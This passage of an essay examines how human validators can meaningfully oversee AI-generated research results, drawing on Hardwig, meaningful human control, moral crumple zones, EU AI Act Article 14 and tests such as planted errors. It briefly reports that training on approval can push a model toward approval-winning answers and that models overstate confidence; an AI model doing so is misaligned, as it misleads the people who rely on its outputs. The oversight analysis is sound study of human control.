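Hardwig has a good answer to anyone who thinks validators should understand everything they approve. A person who insisted on checking every belief would end up with cruder and less reliable ones. But Hardwig is defending belief without checking, and a validator is also supposed to exercise control. He says a layman who accepts someone as an expert cannot rationally reject the expert's view. The layman can raise objections, but only the expert can judge whether they are any good.

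If a validator is the layman and the AI is the expert, Hardwig's argument implies that the validator should approve. Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time. A validator who always defers will also be right 95% of the time, which is probably more often than if they relied on their own judgement, but they will catch none of the AI's errors. The validator's belief is reasonable, but anyone who trusts the AI learns nothing more from their signature.

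*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) distinguishes experts, who have to meet an absolute standard, from authorities, who only have to know more than the person relying on them. One definition the paper discusses also requires an authority to help that person achieve their intellectual aims. A validator aims to find out whether a result is wrong, and an AI that only supplies answers doesn't help much with that.

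### Checking the expert instead of the result

Hardwig allows a layman to refuse to defer to an expert who is biased, lying, protecting colleagues or giving in to pressure from others in the field. The validator could therefore try to judge the AI's trustworthiness instead of its result. People do this with a human expert by looking at the expert's track record and interests, asking other experts, and counting on the expert's fear of punishment.

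An AI system's track record can be better than any doctor's, because developers can test it on thousands of cases and a record earned by one copy applies to every copy. But the record covers only questions whose answers somebody could check. It is also weak evidence about the next model, which may replace the current one within months. Outsiders often can't inspect the record. Of the 24 AI research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% had public code, but only 38% had public random seeds or logs, which are needed to reproduce a run.

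Without a good record, people may rely on worse evidence. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) notes that people can trust an apparent explanation even when its content is random and unrelated to the output. Asking the system how sure it is may not help. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge*, cite a 2024 survey in which language models gave ranges with a stated confidence of 99%, but on average only 65% of the ranges contained the right answer.

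Shared interests are harder to establish. A surgeon who wants to keep practising has a reason to want the patient to live. Training on approval can push a model towards answers that win approval, as it did in Kenton's experiment with an AI judge. Hardwig observes that bias matters more when the listener is a layman, because an expert's peers can test the argument and will discover the bias. The company that built the AI also benefits from announcing a breakthrough, so its assurances need the same caution.

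A layman can ask other experts about the first expert. Hardwig says this refines the layman's dependence on experts without ending it, but asking is still valuable when the other experts have looked at the evidence. In the particle experiment, somebody understood each part. With an AI breakthrough, the public may trust a validator who trusts a second AI with the same blind spots as the first, and nobody in the chain has examined the evidence. The certification of the Riemann Hypothesis proof is different because the chain ends with a proof that anyone can run through a checker. Hardwig had a person in mind at the end of the chain, but a proof that people can test for themselves seems at least as good.

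Sanctions carry over least well from scientists to AI models. Hardwig notes that scientists are horrified when one of them turns out to be a fraud, because each relies on work they could not check. Fraud can end a scientist's career, which gives others a reason to be honest, but a model has no career to lose. Its developers can withdraw or retrain it, and courts can punish the company, which may make the company more careful, though the person who signed the approval is often the easiest to punish.

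### Two conditions for meaningful control

In the debate over autonomous weapons, many governments agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force, but nobody had a detailed account of what that meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offer one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They say that being "in the loop" is not enough, because someone whose job is to press a button when a light comes on may have neither the information nor the options to affect what happens.

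Their first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts. They adapt the idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a true belief counts as knowledge only if the person would hold it if it were true and would not hold it if it were false. One program they describe learned to distinguish wolves from huskies in photos by detecting snow in the background. It did well on the photos it was given, but it would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

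The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person who helps design or use the system to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them responsible. They don't have to be present when something goes wrong. Similarly, a drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the time of a crash but is responsible for having chosen to drink.

The tracing condition requires the same person to understand both the system's limits and their own responsibility for its use. If a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for how they use it, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, nobody meets the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call this a responsibility gap.

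In validation, tracking means rejecting a result if it is wrong and accepting it if it is right. A validator whose catch rate, *c*, is no higher than their false-alarm rate, *f*, does not track correctness.

The people who certified the Riemann Hypothesis proof plausibly met both conditions without understanding the argument. The proof checkers would almost certainly have rejected an invalid proof. Andrew Sutherland and the others knew what the checkers could establish, compared the formal statement with the official one, and put their names to the verdict. Someone who approved the proof because Claude had been right before would have failed to track its correctness, even though the proof was correct.

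A manager deciding whether to release an AI system is in a worse position if the case for its safety is an AI-written assessment that nobody can properly evaluate. There is the same gap as with the weapon. The manager knows that people will blame them if the release goes wrong, but may not understand the system's limits. The engineers may understand more but assume that the decision, and so the responsibility, is the manager's.

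Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would deal with part of this problem in advance. They argue that pilots have a duty to check before takeoff that the cockpit's automatic systems will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers must not make this check too difficult. Validators could similarly ask, before accepting the job, how they would find out if a result were wrong. If they have no answer, their approval won't depend on whether the result is right.

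Changing the conditions in which the system works can also help. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that can't deal safely with cyclists. The equivalent for a research AI would be to give it only tasks whose results somebody can check. They leave open how reliable tracking has to be. A validator who catches 80% of errors may be good enough for routine code but far from good enough for the release of a dangerous system.

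### Blame without control

Without that kind of control, a validator can still serve as someone to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people can misattribute responsibility to a person who had little control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone protects the driver in a crash, while a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator, as the ethnography organisation EPIC explains. Elish's examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France plane, and the safety driver in an Uber car, according to Memex, the blog of the journalist John Naughton.

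In 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She bore some blame, because investigators found that she had been watching her phone. But people are bad at watching for something that almost never happens, so a system that depended on her attention was likely to fail at some point.

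Validators can end up in the same position. A reviewer whose workload has doubled may have signed off on errors they would have caught with more time. Ralph Furman and Levent Alpöge, by contrast, had rederived the argument in Claude's paper on zeta zeros when they accepted responsibility for its errors, so they had as much control as responsibility.

Heavier penalties don't necessarily help. Suppose 5% of results are wrong and the validator pays a penalty *L* for each wrong result they approve. If careful work raises their catch rate from 10% to 80%, it saves them an average of

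0.05 × (0.8 − 0.1) × L = 0.035L

per result. If they can't judge the work, and effort raises the catch rate only from 10% to 12%, it saves them 0.001*L*. The penalty would have to be 35 times larger to make the same effort worthwhile. A validator facing such a penalty would do better to reject almost everything or find another job.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The first paragraph of Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which INNOQ's *Human Oversight* reproduces, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or score borrowers, and AI built into products such as medical devices. The Act exempts AI built and used solely for scientific research, so Article 14 will not cover most validation of research results. The article still sets out in some detail what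 a legislature expects of an overseer.

The fourth paragraph of Article 14 lists five things that the system must enable its overseer to do. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the wording of the first two, and BAUER GROUP's *Human Oversight*, a company's compliance documentation, summarises all five. A validator can do some of them even without an independent way to check the system's output.

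Under clause (a), the overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies. A validator can learn the system's limits from documentation, including measured error rates, and can notice when it crashes or gives an absurd answer. But a validator who can't check results won't recognize a plausible wrong one as an anomaly, and so could satisfy this clause only in part.

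Clause (b) requires the overseer to be able to remain aware of automation bias. Any validator could satisfy this, but awareness alone does little, as Recchia's participants found when they checked answers they knew might be wrong. *Automation bias in the AI Act* examines how hard the requirement would be to enforce, and argues that the Act focuses on providers and doesn't do enough about design and context as causes of the bias.

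Clause (c) is about interpreting the output correctly. A bank employee can know what a credit score of 0.8 means without knowing whether it is right for a particular customer. The validators of the Riemann Hypothesis proof could read its formal statement, so they would have satisfied this clause too.

Clause (d) gives the overseer the power to ignore, override or reverse the output. A validator needs only the authority to do this, but without a way to check outputs, they have no good basis for choosing which to override. Jarmak describes a 2022 study in which Ben Green compared 41 government policies on human oversight with research on how people work with computers, and concluded that people generally could not do what the policies asked. A validator can also appear to have authority that doesn't work in practice. Jarmak suggests testing this by following a proposed action to see whether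 a rejection blocks it and whether a changed action needs fresh approval, a test his own approval queue failed.

Clause (e) requires a way to interrupt the system safely. A validator who can't judge any of the results can still press a stop button, which is useful. OpenAI used this power after its security breach. But the validator also needs to know when to stop the system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that someone monitoring an agent needs a signal that distinguishes bad actions from merely unusual ones.

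A validator who cannot check anything could therefore formally satisfy most of the list. A court might still decide that the oversight was not "effective", as Article 14's first paragraph requires. The Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, which supports a stricter reading. Article 14 requires verification only when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Two competent people must then separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

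None of these duties applies yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules will apply to listed uses such as recruitment from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027.

### Testing the validator

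Several proposals from 2026 would test whether human review works instead of assuming it does. *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026), a framework for AI agents in drug development, treats human review as one of the safeguards a company has to validate, and would have the company judge an agent's risk by what it could do if the safeguards failed. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that if approvals are a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than company policy says. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that someone who approves only a plan can't catch a mistake in how the agent carries it out, while someone who sees every action may miss the important one.

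Companies have good reason to run such tests. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed AI systems, 74% of which relied mainly on people to evaluate the output. It also cites an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. The participants were confident but missed defects that produced no visible error, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of specific faults.

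*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) lists conditions for effective review and a way to measure each one. Its main measures would show different things, and other proposals share several of them.

| Measure | What it could show | What it would not show |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection rate | That a validator rejects too few results to be catching the errors | Whether the rejected results were the wrong ones |
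| Review time | That a validator approved work too quickly to have read it | Whether a slower validator could judge it |
| Judgement recorded before seeing the AI's verdict | How often the validator has an opinion of their own | Whether that opinion is right |
| Seeded errors, which testers plant on purpose | The catch rate for errors of the kind planted | The catch rate for errors nobody thought of |
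| Stop drills | Whether the stop works, and how fast | Whether anyone would know when to use it |

Rejection rates are easy to record and easy to misread. A validator's rejection rate is

R = ec + (1 − e)f

where *e* is the share of results that are wrong. The good validator from the first section, with *e* = 0.2, *c* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.1, rejects 24% of results. Somebody who rejected a random 24% would have the same record, but 20% of the results they approved would be wrong, compared with 5% for the good validator.

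A very low rejection rate can show that a validator misses most errors. Since *R* is at least *ec*, the catch rate can't be higher than *R/e*. If 20% of results are wrong and the validator rejects 2%, they catch at most a tenth of the errors. This calculation requires knowing *e*, which nobody does for breakthroughs.

Review time is similar. If a report takes half an hour to read and the median approval takes 40 seconds, most of the approvals mean very little. But a long review can also fail, as it did for Recchia's participants.

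Validators who record a judgement before seeing the AI's verdict cannot simply copy it. For a breakthrough, the record would be most useful if it allowed the answer "I can't tell", which is in effect what the referees of the Kepler conjecture proof said. A manager who saw that answer on half of the forms would know how many approvals depended on trust. Liu and colleagues propose recording who has validated each piece of an AI's reasoning, so that later users can rely on it. The record should also show whether the validator understood the reasoning, ran a reliable check, or took it on trust, because otherwise later users may rely on a signature with no evidence behind it.

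Planting errors comes closest to measuring a validator's catch rate. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* suggests showing reviewers harmless proposals that contain a serious mistake, and blocking the proposals before they take effect. The samples have to be fairly large, because a validator who catches 16 of 20 planted errors, or 80%, could plausibly have a true catch rate anywhere from about 56% to 94%. The test should also include results known to be correct, because a validator who rejects everything would catch every planted error.

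The measured rate also depends on how much evidence the reviewer can consult. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer on drafts that misstated some figures from company accounts. When the reviewer could look up one line of the accounts, it caught about a third of the errors, and with nine lookups it caught all of them. It also looked up more lines when told that errors were more common. People, too, search less carefully when errors are rare, so a test with many planted errors will probably overstate the share of errors a validator catches in ordinary work.

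Testers could run this kind of test on the breakthrough itself, even if nobody knows whether it is right. They could plant a known mistake, for example by reversing an inequality that the argument depends on or swapping two columns of data, then give some validators the original and others the altered version. If validators approved both equally often, their approval of the original would be no evidence that it was free of that kind of mistake. The company would then need a different check before relying on the result, and it would be unfair to blame the validators for missing an error that the test had shown they couldn't see.
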